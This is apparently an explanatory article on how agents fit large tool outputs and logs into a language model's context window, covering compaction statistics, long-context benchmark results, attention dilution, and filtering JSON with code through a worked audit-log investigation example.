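# Fitting large external data into a language model's context window: filtering, staged summarising and lost evidence

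## What is a context window, and how much raw data fits in one?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. Its context window is the maximum amount of text it can take in at a time. This limit rarely matters in ordinary conversation, but when a company connects the model to a search engine, a database or a server's logs, a single query can return more text than the window holds. Software then has to shorten the results before the model reads them, and may remove the line that contained the answer.

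### Tokens, and what shares the window

Developers measure the window in tokens, the pieces into which software splits text for the model. Gartenberg's *What is a long context window?*, a Google explainer, describes a token as a smallest building block, such as part of a word or of an image. A common English word is usually one token and a rare word several, so AI Toolbox, a website on AI products, puts a million tokens at roughly 750,000 words, or a book of 1,500 pages. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, assumes fewer tokens per page. Its *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, which would make a million tokens about 2,500 pages.

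Neither rule of thumb applies to machine data. Brackets, quotation marks and colons all use tokens, and a random identifier such as "req_5d20e8a1" breaks into several short pieces because it matches no dictionary word. An exact figure requires counting the tokens, and Google's *Understand and count tokens* documents a function that does this.

The context window holds everything the model works with on one call: the operator's standing instructions, the conversation history, any external data, and the model's own output, including the reasoning it produces before its answer. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, which is the sum of the maximum input (922,000) and the maximum output (128,000).

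In late 2026, the leading models of the three best-known American developers all have windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives Claude Fable 5.2 a window of 1 million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, has the same three limits as its predecessor, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a listing in a software directory. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a window of 1,048,576 tokens, according to 杨 (2026), *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. Argon can in principle write that many tokens too, but its input, reasoning and answer share the window, so a very long answer leaves room for only a short input.

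Many users have a smaller window than this. The free version of the Gemini app offers 32,000 tokens, according to AI Toolbox. Price also limits how much data users can send. TrustList reports that GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens, and that the price doubles for the whole input when a request exceeds 272,000 input tokens. One call with 800,000 fresh tokens therefore costs $12.80. Models also use long inputs less reliably than short ones, so filling the window is seldom the best choice, even for users who can afford it.

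### Agents and tool outputs

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model in a programming agent reasons about the task, chooses an action, runs a tool, observes the result, and repeats these steps until the task is complete. A tool may be a web search, a database query or a command that opens a file. The raw text it returns is the tool output.

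A language model has no memory between calls, so the agent software resends the accumulated record each time, with the newest output at the end. A 10,000-token log that the agent opened at its third step still takes up 10,000 tokens at its fortieth step, unless something removes it.

Most tool outputs are short, but a few are enormous. Liu and colleagues found that when a programming agent compiles its code successfully, the median output is roughly 60 tokens. A failed build often adds seven or eight times as much, because compilers print long error messages. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of sessions with the programming agents Claude Code (from Anthropic) and Codex (from OpenAI), found a much wider spread. The median step added fewer than 900 tokens of new text with either agent, but one Claude Code step in a hundred added more than 232,000, nearly a quarter of a one-million-token window.

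### An example: 60,000 audit records

Suppose that a company finds that someone has changed the bank details on one of its payment accounts without authorisation, and asks an agent to explain how it happened. The evidence is an audit log for November 2026: 60,000 records, about 2,000 a day, in JSON, a common text format that stores data as named fields. A typical record takes about 120 tokens and looks like this:

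```json
{"time": "2026-11-12T03:14:07Z", "actor": "svc-billing-04",
 "action": "payee.update", "target": "acct_88213",
 "field": "iban", "old": "...6819", "new": "...2207",
 "session": "9f3c-71ab", "ip": "203.0.113.58",
 "request_id": "req_5d20e8a1", "status": "ok"}
```

This record shows an automated billing account replacing one bank account number (the "iban" field) with another in the early hours of 12 November. Of the other 59,999 records, only two help explain the change. The first shows that someone logged in as the billing account twelve minutes earlier, under the same session number (9f3c-71ab), from an internet address the account had never used before. The second shows that an administrator gave the account permission to edit payment details on 3 November, and it looks like hundreds of other routine permission changes. With all three records, the agent can say who gained which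 permission, how the intruder used it and what the intruder did. Without the permission record, the agent can describe the break-in but can't explain why a billing account was able to change bank details.

The whole log has 60,000 records of 120 tokens each, or 7.2 million tokens. The agent's model has a window of 1 million. Reserving 128,000 tokens for the longest answer it can write and 72,000 for instructions and history leaves 800,000 for data, enough for 6,666 records. The log is nine times that size. None of the leading models could hold it all, since even the 922,000 tokens of input that OpenAI allows would fit only about 13% of it.

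The agent could read the log in nine loads, one after another, for about $58 at Claude Fable 5.2's list price of $8 per million input tokens. But the permission record and the login would be in different loads, so the agent would have to carry forward a summary of the earlier one. It would have to summarise 6,666 records before it knew that a dull change of permissions among them was going to matter, and the summary could lose that detail.

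### Four ways to respond

The simplest way to handle data that doesn't fit is to keep as much as the window holds, usually the most recent part, and discard the rest. The software can instead keep only certain fields, records or lines, word for word. A third option is to have a model summarise the data and use the summary in place of the original. The data can also stay outside the window, in a file or a database, where the agent searches it and reads only the pieces it requests.

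Cutting off works badly on the audit log. The latest 6,666 records cover the last three and a third days of November, and all three decisive records are older than that. Someone who knew when the change happened could instead keep the three and a third days leading up to it, which would include the login and the change but not the permission from 3 November. If the three records lay at random places in the log, any fixed ninth of it would contain all of them once in 729 cases. Cutting off suits material in which only the latest part matters, which is seldom true of an investigation.

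Working agents use several of these responses, often together. Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Savings*, sort the methods in deployed systems by what each removes. Truncation deletes the oldest messages until the history reaches a target size; OpenAI's programming interface and LangChain, a software library for building agents, both offer it. Tool-result clearing, a form of cutting off that Anthropic offers, replaces older tool outputs with a short placeholder and leaves the rest of the history unchanged. Summarising requires an additional call to a model, and some systems clear old tool outputs before summarising what is left.

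### How often agents run out of room

The best evidence on frequency comes from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant. Liu and colleagues analysed a sample of its agent traffic from the first week of June 2026, which covered 13.5 million sessions by 3.2 million users and some 760 million calls to language models. Among other things, they studied compaction, in which agent software replaces the earlier history with a shorter version so that work can continue.

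Compaction occurs in only 0.5% of model calls and 7.8% of sessions, but those sessions are large, accounting for 44.2% of all tokens, 37.1% of model calls and 38.9% of tool calls. Among sessions with prompts above 100,000 tokens, 22.6% had at least one compaction. The median compaction removed 72.8% of the tokens in the prompt. The middle half removed between 58% and 81%, and about one in sixteen removed 90% or more. Most sessions with compaction had only one, though one session had 40.

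The 44.2% counts every token in any session that compacted at some point, including tokens from before the compaction. Because each call sends the history again, the same text is counted many times in a long session. The figure therefore shows that a large part of the computing work goes into sessions that outgrow their context window, but not that compaction touched 44% of the text. The shares are safer to cite than the totals, since the paper gives 95 trillion tokens in its abstract and 44.9 trillion prompt tokens in its description of the dataset. All the traffic was programming work from regions in the United States, and an agent that reads audit logs or web pages may fill its window faster or slower.

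The software often compacts the prompt before the window is full. The median compaction began at 66% of the model's limit, with clusters near 50%, 65%, 80% and 100%, which Liu and colleagues attribute partly to different rules for different models. *TraceLab* also found that large reductions were rare in Claude Code and Codex, but in those tools they usually happened close to the limit. How much of the window an agent uses therefore depends partly on its developers' settings.

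The Copilot records contain token counts and tool names but no text, so they show how much compaction removed, not whether anyone needed it afterwards.

### What fills an agent's context

In the Copilot sample, the median prompt to a programming agent was 68,000 tokens long, about 275 times the median reply of 247 tokens. Contexts were even longer in *TraceLab*, where the median step began with about 126,000 tokens of earlier context in Claude Code and 116,000 in Codex. One Claude step in a hundred began with more than 918,000 tokens, close to the limit of a million-token window.

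On average, 48% of a Copilot prompt was conversation history, 28% was messages from tool calls, 14% was the system prompt (the product developers' standing instructions), and 10% was instructions specific to the code project and other context. By contrast, in *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that tool outputs took the largest share of the accumulated context and kept growing as the agent worked. They examined records of real use of agents built on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

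The two findings probably conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues do not break down their "history" category, which may well include tool outputs from earlier rounds of the same session. Their sample also includes many brief exchanges, and a fifth of the rounds involved no tool. He and colleagues focused on long tasks, where tool outputs accumulate. Their ranking is the better guide for an agent that mostly queries a log. In the audit example, the data would take up 80% of the window by design.

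Tool outputs are also hard to shorten. He and colleagues point out that they mix prose and code, which can be heavily compressed, with exact values such as file paths and identifiers, where one wrong character can make a later action fail. The audit log has the same mixture. A summary could accurately describe the login of 12 November as "the billing account logged in from a new address" but omit the session number that links it to the change twelve minutes later.

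## Do models read long inputs as reliably as short ones?

The agent in the audit example can load 6,666 records at once, but the model may miss some of them. Models have quickly become better at finding a single passage. In 2023, well-known models often missed a passage in the middle of a few thousand tokens. By September 2026, the best models could pick one of eight near-identical passages out of most of a million tokens with few errors. Tasks that depend on many lines at once still get harder as the input grows, and older or smaller models lose accuracy on both kinds of task.

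### How researchers test reading

The developer Greg Kamradt created the best-known test, Needle in a Haystack, in 2023. The tester inserts one sentence (the needle) into a long, unrelated document and asks a question that only this sentence answers. Repeating this at many document lengths and insertion points shows where a model fails. Models soon scored close to 100%, and many people concluded that long inputs were no longer a problem.

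The original test is easy because the question and the needle share most of their words. *Context Rot*, a 2025 report by Hong, Troynikov and Huber from the database company Chroma, contrasts it with NoLiMa, a benchmark that removes this overlap. One NoLiMa question asks which character has been to Helsinki, while the needle mentions only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Since 72.4% of NoLiMa's question-needle pairs need outside knowledge of this kind, a wrong answer may reflect a gap in knowledge rather than poor reading.

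Reliability also depends on the filler. A model can easily ignore text on an unrelated subject, but it has more trouble with distractors, which resemble the evidence but don't answer the question. In the audit log, the hundreds of routine permission changes are distractors when the model is looking for the one made on 3 November.

Many tests also make the task harder as they make the input longer. If the task is to trace links through a network, for example, a longer input means a bigger network, so the model has more to work out as well as more to read. A test isolates the effect of length only if it keeps the question the same and adds nothing but filler.

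### Where the fact sits

The most cited early result concerns where the answer appears in the input. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 2,655 real questions from Google searches, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The others were the passages a search system ranked most relevant to the question among those without the answer. The researchers then varied the position of the answer passage from the start of the list to the end.

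Accuracy was high when the right passage came at the start or end of the input and low when it came in between. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only the right passage and 56.1% when given no passages. When the right passage was in the middle of 20 or 30, the model did worse than it had with no passages.

*Lost in the Middle* also includes a simpler experiment that resembles a log lookup. The input was a JSON object with 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model was given one identifier and had to return the one paired with it. Claude 1.3 did this almost perfectly, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and some other models again did worst when the pair was in the middle of the input. Putting the question both before and after the data made lookups nearly perfect, but hardly helped with the Wikipedia passages.

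Later work has weakened the rule that models read the middle of a long input least reliably. *HELMET* (2024), a set of long-input tests, placed the needle at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the needle was near the end, and in long inputs they often did better with the middle than the beginning. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes the weakness in the middle to training that never taught models that any position may matter. A 7-billion-parameter model missed much less information in the middle after training on artificial questions whose answers lay in segments of about 128 tokens, within contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. In 2025, Hong and colleagues tested 11 needle positions and found no notable difference between them.

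The U-shaped curve therefore describes certain 2023 models better than language models in general. A bias toward text near the end of the input has lasted longer and also appears in tests on tool outputs.

### Wording and lookalikes

The Chroma tests covered 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. Hong and colleagues wrote eight needles for each of two subjects and measured how close each was in meaning to its question, using cosine similarity between embeddings (lists of numbers that represent what a text is about). For needles in a collection of essays, similarity ranged from 0.445 to 0.775. The researchers tested each needle in 11 positions at each of eight input lengths, and the whole project used 194,480 model calls.

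In short inputs, the stronger models found even the needles that shared little with the question. As the filler grew, accuracy on those needles fell faster than on the close matches. The needle and the question stayed the same, so the drop can't be due to a harder pair. This is a problem for the audit agent, which has to find out how someone changed the bank details. The wording of that question is close to the record of the change, but much less like a record that grants a permission.

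A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the damage grew with input length. For a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor gave a professor's advice, and another gave a classmate's advice that the writer no longer believed. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. In an investigation, a reply that no answer was found is less harmful, because it signals that the agent has to search again.

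All 18 models did better when Hong and colleagues shuffled the sentences of the filler essays into random order than when the essays kept their logical flow. They do not explain what causes this, or why performance generally declines as inputs get longer.

Their most realistic test used 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. The full histories averaged about 113,000 tokens, while short versions containing only the parts needed for an answer averaged about 300. Every model did better with the short versions. Part of the gap for Claude came from refusals to answer. For example, Sonnet 4 responded that the history gave no dates for two events, although it did. People who knew the answers made the short versions, using labels in the dataset and manual editing. The gap therefore shows the gain from perfect selection, and a real filter would gain less because it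 makes mistakes.

### Length without the search

A model that answers wrongly may have failed to find the evidence, or may have found it and reasoned badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate these two causes. They used short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, and a simple exercise in adding up three of 50 listed numbers. They put the facts at the start of the input and the question at the end, with filler in between. In one run the model had to recite the facts and the question, and a single differing character counted as failure. In a separate run it had to solve the problem.

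Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with a stated window of 128,000 tokens, could recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems at a length of 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than with short inputs. In the addition exercise, about 7,000 tokens of essays lowered its score by 59 points from a baseline of 96%, while exact recitation fell by only 8 points.

Replacing the essays with blank spaces reduced the losses but did not eliminate them. With 30,000 spaces, Llama lost 48 points on addition and another small model, Mistral-7B, lost 30 on arithmetic word problems. In one example, the model had to compute x3 given x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces in the input, it correctly stated that x2 is 100, but a few lines later it wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not answer.

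Adding spaces generally hurt the larger commercial models much less. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no errors in the addition exercise at any length. On the word problems, GPT-4o lost 7 points at 30,000 spaces, while Gemini gained 6. On general knowledge, GPT-4o lost 1 point and Gemini lost 3.9. Claude lost 67.6, but this is so far from the other two results that it is a poor guide to the usual effect of length. Du and colleagues did not run the recitation test on the commercial models because they sometimes refused to recite, so the evidence for perfect retrieval comes only from the two small models.

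One proposed remedy is to have the model first copy out the relevant passages, then answer in a new prompt that contains only those passages and the question. On word problems with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's score from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained less on a harder set of questions over many documents, rising from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens and from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000. The method works only when the copying is accurate, because the second step can't recover a passage the model missed in the first.

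### Long tool outputs

Essays and blank spaces are poor substitutes for database replies. In the IBM study *LongFuncEval*, Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025) used real JSON responses from a travel-booking service and wrote 566 questions about flights, hotel rooms, seats and rental cars. Some questions asked for one value, such as the cleanliness rating of a particular car. Others asked for every record that met a condition, or for a result drawn from all records, such as the lowest price. The researchers lengthened the responses from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, within the models' 128,000-token windows.

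GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.64, Llama-3.1-70B's from 0.74 to 0.35, and Mistral-large's from 0.72 to 0.06. The models were almost equal at 10,000 tokens, so a trial on short inputs would have given a developer no reason to prefer one of them. Even at that length, the best model got about a quarter of the questions wrong, though the grading was strict and a correct value inside a wordy reply could count as an error.

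The length test always asked about the first record, which is further from the question in longer responses, so position could have contributed to the decline. To check, Kate and colleagues kept the response at 80,000 tokens and moved the relevant record from the first position to the eighth. Every model did better with the later position, but mostly not by enough to explain the decline. Llama-3.1-70B reached at most 0.43, compared with 0.74 on short responses, and Mistral-large reached 0.26.

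The type of question mattered too. Extracting single values was easier for GPT-4o than filtering or calculating across records, where it lost 10 to 20%. A program can do that filtering and calculation exactly, which is one reason to let an agent query JSON with code rather than read it directly.

In another experiment, models needed a value from early in a conversation to make a later tool call. Llama-3.1-70B made the correct call in 96 to 99% of cases at every length when the value appeared in a user's sentence, but when it appeared in a JSON response, the success rate was 38% at 10,000 tokens and 19% at 80,000. Some smaller models trained for tool use handled JSON better than sentences, but their accuracy also fell with length. ToolACE-8B fell from 91% to 29% on the JSON version.

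### Scores of the 2026 models

Developers have since replaced all the models used in these experiments. The most demanding current test of finding a passage is OpenAI's MRCR v2. As *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) explains, the tester places several requests in the same format, with their replies, in a long conversation full of distractors, then asks for one of the replies by number. In the eight-needle version, the conversation might contain eight requests for a poem about rain, and the model would have to reproduce the third poem. It can't rely on matching words, because all eight requests match.

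OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. These are each model's best scores at any effort setting, so a user who chooses a lower setting may get worse results. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, commented that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the long-standing difficulties with long inputs.

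Rapid improvement can make comparisons between models misleading. According to *Long Context Benchmarks*, GPT-5.2 seemed to stay accurate at every length tested, but the test stopped at 256,000 tokens, the limit of the model's window. The decline became visible only when GPT-5.4 extended the window to a million tokens. Steady accuracy up to the limit of one window therefore doesn't show that accuracy will hold in a longer one.

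GraphWalks, another OpenAI test, requires more of the input. The model receives a network as a long list of links between random codes. In the version called BFS (breadth-first search), it starts at one code and has to work outward through the links to find the codes it can reach. In the version called Parents, it has to find the codes that link directly to a given one. The score, F1, rewards an answer for including the right codes and penalises it for wrong ones. According to Agentpedia, a website on AI agents, Anthropic's system card of June 2026 gives these results for Claude Mythos 5, the restricted version of Claude Fable 5, and for the older Claude Opus 4.8. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model.)

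| Model | Test | Shorter input | Longer input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR v2, eight needles | 100.0 (256K–512K) | 96.3 (512K–1M) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR v2, eight needles | 91.5 (256K–512K) | 73.8 (512K–1M) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks BFS | 91.1 (256K) | 79.4 (1M) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks BFS | 85.9 (256K) | 68.1 (1M) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks Parents | – | 97.5 (1M) |

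Hong and colleagues point out that the longer input also describes a bigger network, so the fall from 91.1 to 79.4 reflects both length and difficulty. A cleaner comparison is between the two scores at a million tokens, where Mythos 5 gets 97.5 for finding the links that point to one code and 79.4 for following links from code to code. It seems to locate items reliably in an input of that size but to lose accuracy when the answer depends on a chain of them.

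The published figures are not enough to rank developers. OpenAI's table has no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists only one test, ProgramBench, under long context. The benchmark table on Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2* has no row for finding passages in long inputs.

For lookups, the older results no longer describe the strongest models. A long input poses little risk to a company that uses Astra to find one record it can describe. The audit question is harder because it involves three records. If the chance of finding each one were 96.3%, and the errors were independent, the agent would find all three 89% of the time. At GPT-5.6 Sol's 73.8%, it would find all three only 40% of the time. Both figures are rough and probably optimistic, because in MRCR the model is told which item to find, while the audit agent has to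 realise that a permission record matters. Going from the changed account to the session, and then to the login and the permission, is more like following links in GraphWalks.

Some questions need nearly every line. If the company asks how many permission changes each administrator made in November, one missed record makes the answer wrong. The Chroma report includes an extreme case, in which the model only has to copy a text made of one word repeated up to 10,000 times, with a single different word somewhere in it. All the models tested in 2025 got worse as the text grew. Some stopped early or kept repeating the word until they hit their output limit, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced text unrelated to the input. Because the output grows with the input, this test measures writing as much as reading. A program is safer for such tasks, and so are Recursive Language Models, in which a model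 uses code to call itself on pieces of the input.

### Chroma's commercial interest

Chroma sells a database that finds relevant passages so that a model need not read everything. Its report that long inputs make models unreliable is good advertising for that product, and the report's web page includes an invitation to apply for jobs at the company. Chroma also chose the tasks, wrote the needles and decided which comparisons to present.

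They also published their code, and studies by others support the main finding. Du and colleagues, from several universities, Amazon and a national laboratory, used their own tasks and filler and also found that longer inputs reduced performance. Kate and colleagues at IBM found the same with JSON. Amazon and IBM sell data products too, so both have some interest in the result. The strongest confirmation comes from model developers, who benefit if long inputs appear to work well. OpenAI charges by the token and advertises million-token windows, yet its own table shows GPT-5.6 Sol scoring almost 18 points lower in the longer of the two length ranges.

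Other studies don't support everything in the Chroma report. Its finding that a needle's position made no difference conflicts with *HELMET* and *LongFuncEval*, perhaps because its needles were easier to spot than a record among similar records. Only Chroma's own experiments support its result on shuffled text. The report's title, which suggests that inputs rot as they grow, fits the models of mid-2025 better than Astra.

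### Attention spread over more tokens

One explanation for the decline involves attention, the mechanism models use to draw on earlier tokens. To produce each token, a model compares its current state with every earlier token and scores each for relevance. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The weights determine how much each token contributes to the next step.

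Suppose that one token is relevant, that its score exceeds the score of every other token by 10, and that the n other tokens all have equal scores. The relevant token then receives the weight

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n)

Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, the weight is 0.96 when n is 1,000. It falls to 0.5 at 22,000 tokens, 0.18 at 100,000 and 0.02 at a million. It falls because the small weights of the other tokens add up, even though the token is as relevant as before. Each thousandfold increase in filler takes another 6.9 points of lead to offset, so keeping a weight of 0.96 among a million tokens would require a lead of about 16.9 instead of 10.

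This picture describes a single attention step with invented scores. A real model has many layers, and each layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, some of which may give high scores to exactly the kind of token in question. Early layers can collect information so that later layers can retrieve it more easily. Training can also widen the gap between the scores of relevant tokens and those of filler. Even if the evidence gets a low weight, the model can still answer correctly when the filler's contributions largely cancel out. A model that writes out its reasoning can also copy the evidence into its output and work from the copy. Astra's 96.3% near one million tokens shows that the arithmetic sets no fixed limit.

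There is some experimental evidence that spreading matters. In one version of their test, Du and colleagues put the blank spaces before the facts, so that the facts always stood directly before the question and only the number of other tokens grew with length. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. However, long runs of spaces are unusual text and may hurt a small model's performance for other reasons.

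### Few long examples in training

Models may also read distant text badly because long distances between tokens are rare in their training data. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts how often each distance occurs. A text of L tokens contains L − i pairs at distance i, so a text of 2,048 tokens contains 2,047 pairs of neighbours but only one pair that is 2,047 tokens apart. Texts shorter than i contain no pairs at that distance. In a widely used training collection cut into pieces of at most 2,048 tokens, distances of 1,024 or more made up less than 20% of the total, and those of 1,536 or more made up less than 5%.

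To test whether practice with long distances between tokens matters, researchers trained two models of 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, one on pieces of up to 2,000 tokens and the other on pieces of up to 4,000. They regularly measured the longest input in which each model could still find at least two of four hidden numbers. The 4,000-token model reached about 1,400 tokens after training on 400 billion tokens, while the 2,000-token model needed about a trillion to reach the same length. But both reached 1,280 tokens once they had met that distance about 100 billion times in training. How often a model had met a distance predicted its success better than its nominal context window did.

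STRING, a method that needs no retraining, changes how existing models number the distances between tokens. It replaces the numbers for distant tokens, which were rare in training, with the more common numbers for shorter distances. This raised the scores of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B by more than 10 points on established long-input tests. The result is stronger evidence than the training comparison because only the numbering changed, not the model's weights or the input text.

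Du and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by blocking all attention to the filler, so that the model could attend only to the facts and the question, as in a short prompt. This prevented attention from spreading across the filler and left only the effect of numerical distance. With 30,000 blocked tokens, both small models lost at least 7.9 points on every task. On programming, Llama fell from 57.3% to 7.3%, a larger drop than with visible spaces. This suggests that the blocking itself may disrupt a model that was not trained on such gaps, so the experiment probably overstates the effect of distance.

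*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) expresses the idea mathematically. Under its assumptions, training can change the attention given to a position by at most a constant multiplied by the learning rate, the number of training steps and the frequency of that position. This limit is close to zero for a position that almost never occurs, but it rises with the number of steps, so developers can make up for rarity with more training on long texts. That would fit the progress between 2023 and 2026 and explain why a targeted set of training questions improved use of the middle of the input so much. One would also expect a model trained mostly on short distances to favour recent text.

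### Why lookalikes do more damage than filler

More practice with distance does not solve the problem of distractors, because they score highly by resembling the relevant text. Suppose the example also included 100 distractor tokens, each scoring only 2 below the relevant token. Under the attention formula, each would take as much weight as 2,981 filler tokens, or about 298,000 for all 100. In a context with 1,000 filler tokens, adding these distractors would lower the relevant token's weight from 0.96 to 0.07.

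The same calculation shows how much shortening the input can help. With the 100 lookalikes and 800,000 tokens of filler, which is the agent's whole budget for data, the relevant token has a weight of 0.02. Removing all but 1,000 tokens of filler raises this only to 0.07, and removing only the lookalikes raises it to 0.03. Doing both brings it back to 0.96. In the audit log, page views and routine payments are easy to discard, but the permission change of 3 November is hard to separate from hundreds that look the same. A filter that gets this wrong removes the evidence along with the distractors.

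## How are fields and records filtered before the model sees them?

Structured data such as the audit log is easier to filter than prose because every value has a name. A program can select exactly the records whose "action" is "payee.update" without interpreting them, however long the log is, and the discarded records use no tokens. The hard part is choosing the condition, because a wrong one can remove relevant records, usually without any sign that they are missing.

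### From schema to result

Filtering structured data takes up to five steps. The model or the surrounding software reads the schema, which lists the fields and the type of value each one holds. It then chooses the fields it needs (field filtering), keeps the records that meet a condition, computes any counts or totals, and returns the result. For example, counting each administrator's permission changes in November takes all five steps and reduces 60,000 records to a table of perhaps twenty lines.

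The first step is easy to get wrong when records have different fields. Suppose the audit log uses 24 field names in total. The bank-details record has 11 of them, while permission records have others, such as "role" for the permission granted. A program that inferred the schema from a single bank-details record would miss "role". *Executable Schema Contracts* (2026) describes software that guards against this by listing every field it finds in the data before it calls the model. The model may refer only to fields on that list.

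A large database's schema may itself be too long for the context window. *DecoSearch* (2026), a system that turns questions into database queries, first has a model extract key terms from the question, then choose tables, then choose columns within those tables. This shortens the prompt by up to a factor of ten for large databases, but a column left out at this stage can't appear in the query.

### Who sets the filter

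A tool's designer can fix some filters in advance. The programming agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) keeps command output word for word if it is no longer than 100 characters. It replaces longer output with a line count, such as "312 lines of output", and saves anything above 8,000 characters to a file. Adding the file rule let a typical session run for 30–40 turns, instead of 15–20, before the agent had to compact its history. Rules like these take little compute and are predictable, but the designer writes them without knowing the question.

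A caller can also request a filter. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a page of developer documentation, lists settings that restrict a search to certain websites or exclude others. Such filtering works only if the service offers a suitable setting and the caller uses values it accepts.

The most flexible option is for the model to write a filter for the task at hand. In *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026), a collection of add-on components for agents, a model writes a short Python function that goes through a large JSON reply and returns only the answer. The developer then needs a secure environment to run the code, since nobody has checked it. (Plain text such as compiler output has no fields to select by, and some systems use a trained pruner for it instead.)

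Many agents combine all three methods. For example, a designer drops some fields, the call specifies a date range, and the model's code filters the results. Later stages cannot restore records that earlier ones removed.

### Cutting down the audit log

Suppose the agent keeps five of the 24 fields: time, actor, action, target and status. If the software prints the values as a table, with the field names only at the top, each record shrinks from 120 tokens to about 25. The log still takes 60,000 × 25 = 1.5 million tokens, nearly twice the 800,000 available.

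The agent therefore has to drop records too. It keeps only those whose actor is an account that edited payment details in November, which leaves 20,000 records, or 500,000 tokens. These fit in the context window and cost about $4 to read at Claude Fable 5.2's list price. Dropping records alone would not have been enough, because the same 20,000 records with all their fields take 2.4 million tokens.

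But the agent can no longer solve the case. Without the "ip" and "session" fields, the intruder's login on 12 November looks like any other login by the billing account. The filter also removed the permission record of 3 November, because its actor is an administrator who never edits payment details and the billing account appears only as its target. Matching accounts in either the actor or the target field would have kept the record, but without "role" the agent could not have seen which permission the administrator granted. Adding "ip", "session" and "role" would bring each record to about 45 tokens and the total to 900,000, which is again too much.

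Code avoids this trade-off because it can use every field of every record and return only a few:

```python
changes = [r for r in log if r["action"] == "payee.update"
           and r["target"] == "acct_88213"]
sessions = {r["session"] for r in changes}
actors = {r["actor"] for r in changes}
related = [r for r in log if r.get("session") in sessions
           or (r["action"] == "permission.grant"
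               and r["target"] in actors)]
print(len(related), related)
```

The program finds the changes to the account and notes who made them and in which session. It then collects every permission granted to those actors and everything from those sessions, including the login. If that comes to 40 full records, the agent reads 4,800 tokens, including all three decisive records. A few more lines of code could check whether the billing account had used that internet address before.

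The program succeeds only because the model's filter happened to include permission events under the exact name used in the log. If that name were "role.assign", the same code would run without an error and return the break-in without its cause. Printing all action names with their counts first would prevent that and would use a few hundred tokens.

### Code against direct reading: the IBM-led study

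*How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025), from the group that produced *LongFuncEval*, gives the most detailed comparison. It uses 1,298 questions about JSON replies from six real interfaces, covering hotels, hotel rooms, rental cars, aircraft seats, shoes and company filings. Of these questions, 580 ask for a single value, 394 for all entries that meet a condition, and 324 for a calculation over several entries. Fifteen models, 13 of them open, answered the questions both by reading the JSON directly and by writing a Python function, which the researchers' software then ran on the data.

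According to the paper's text, code was more accurate overall for 13 of the 15 models, but its results table gives 12 when the models had no schema and 14 when they had one. On single values, direct reading was more accurate for 10 of the 15 without a schema. With a schema, code was more accurate for every model on both filtering and calculation. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for three models that had the schema.

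| Model | Method | Single value | Filtering | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Direct reading | 95.7 | 44.7 | 56.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Code | 78.8 | 64.2 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | Direct reading | 90.5 | 41.9 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4o | Code | 79.7 | 60.7 | 84.6 |
| GPT-oss-120b | Direct reading | 31.6 | 0.0 | 55.9 |
| GPT-oss-120b | Code | 86.4 | 67.5 | 96.6 |

Part of code's lead comes from the strict grading, since models that read the JSON directly were more likely to surround a correct value with extra text. Replies were also limited to 1,000 tokens, so a model that reasons at length may have reached the limit before answering. A cutoff like this probably explains why GPT-oss-120b scored zero on filtering.

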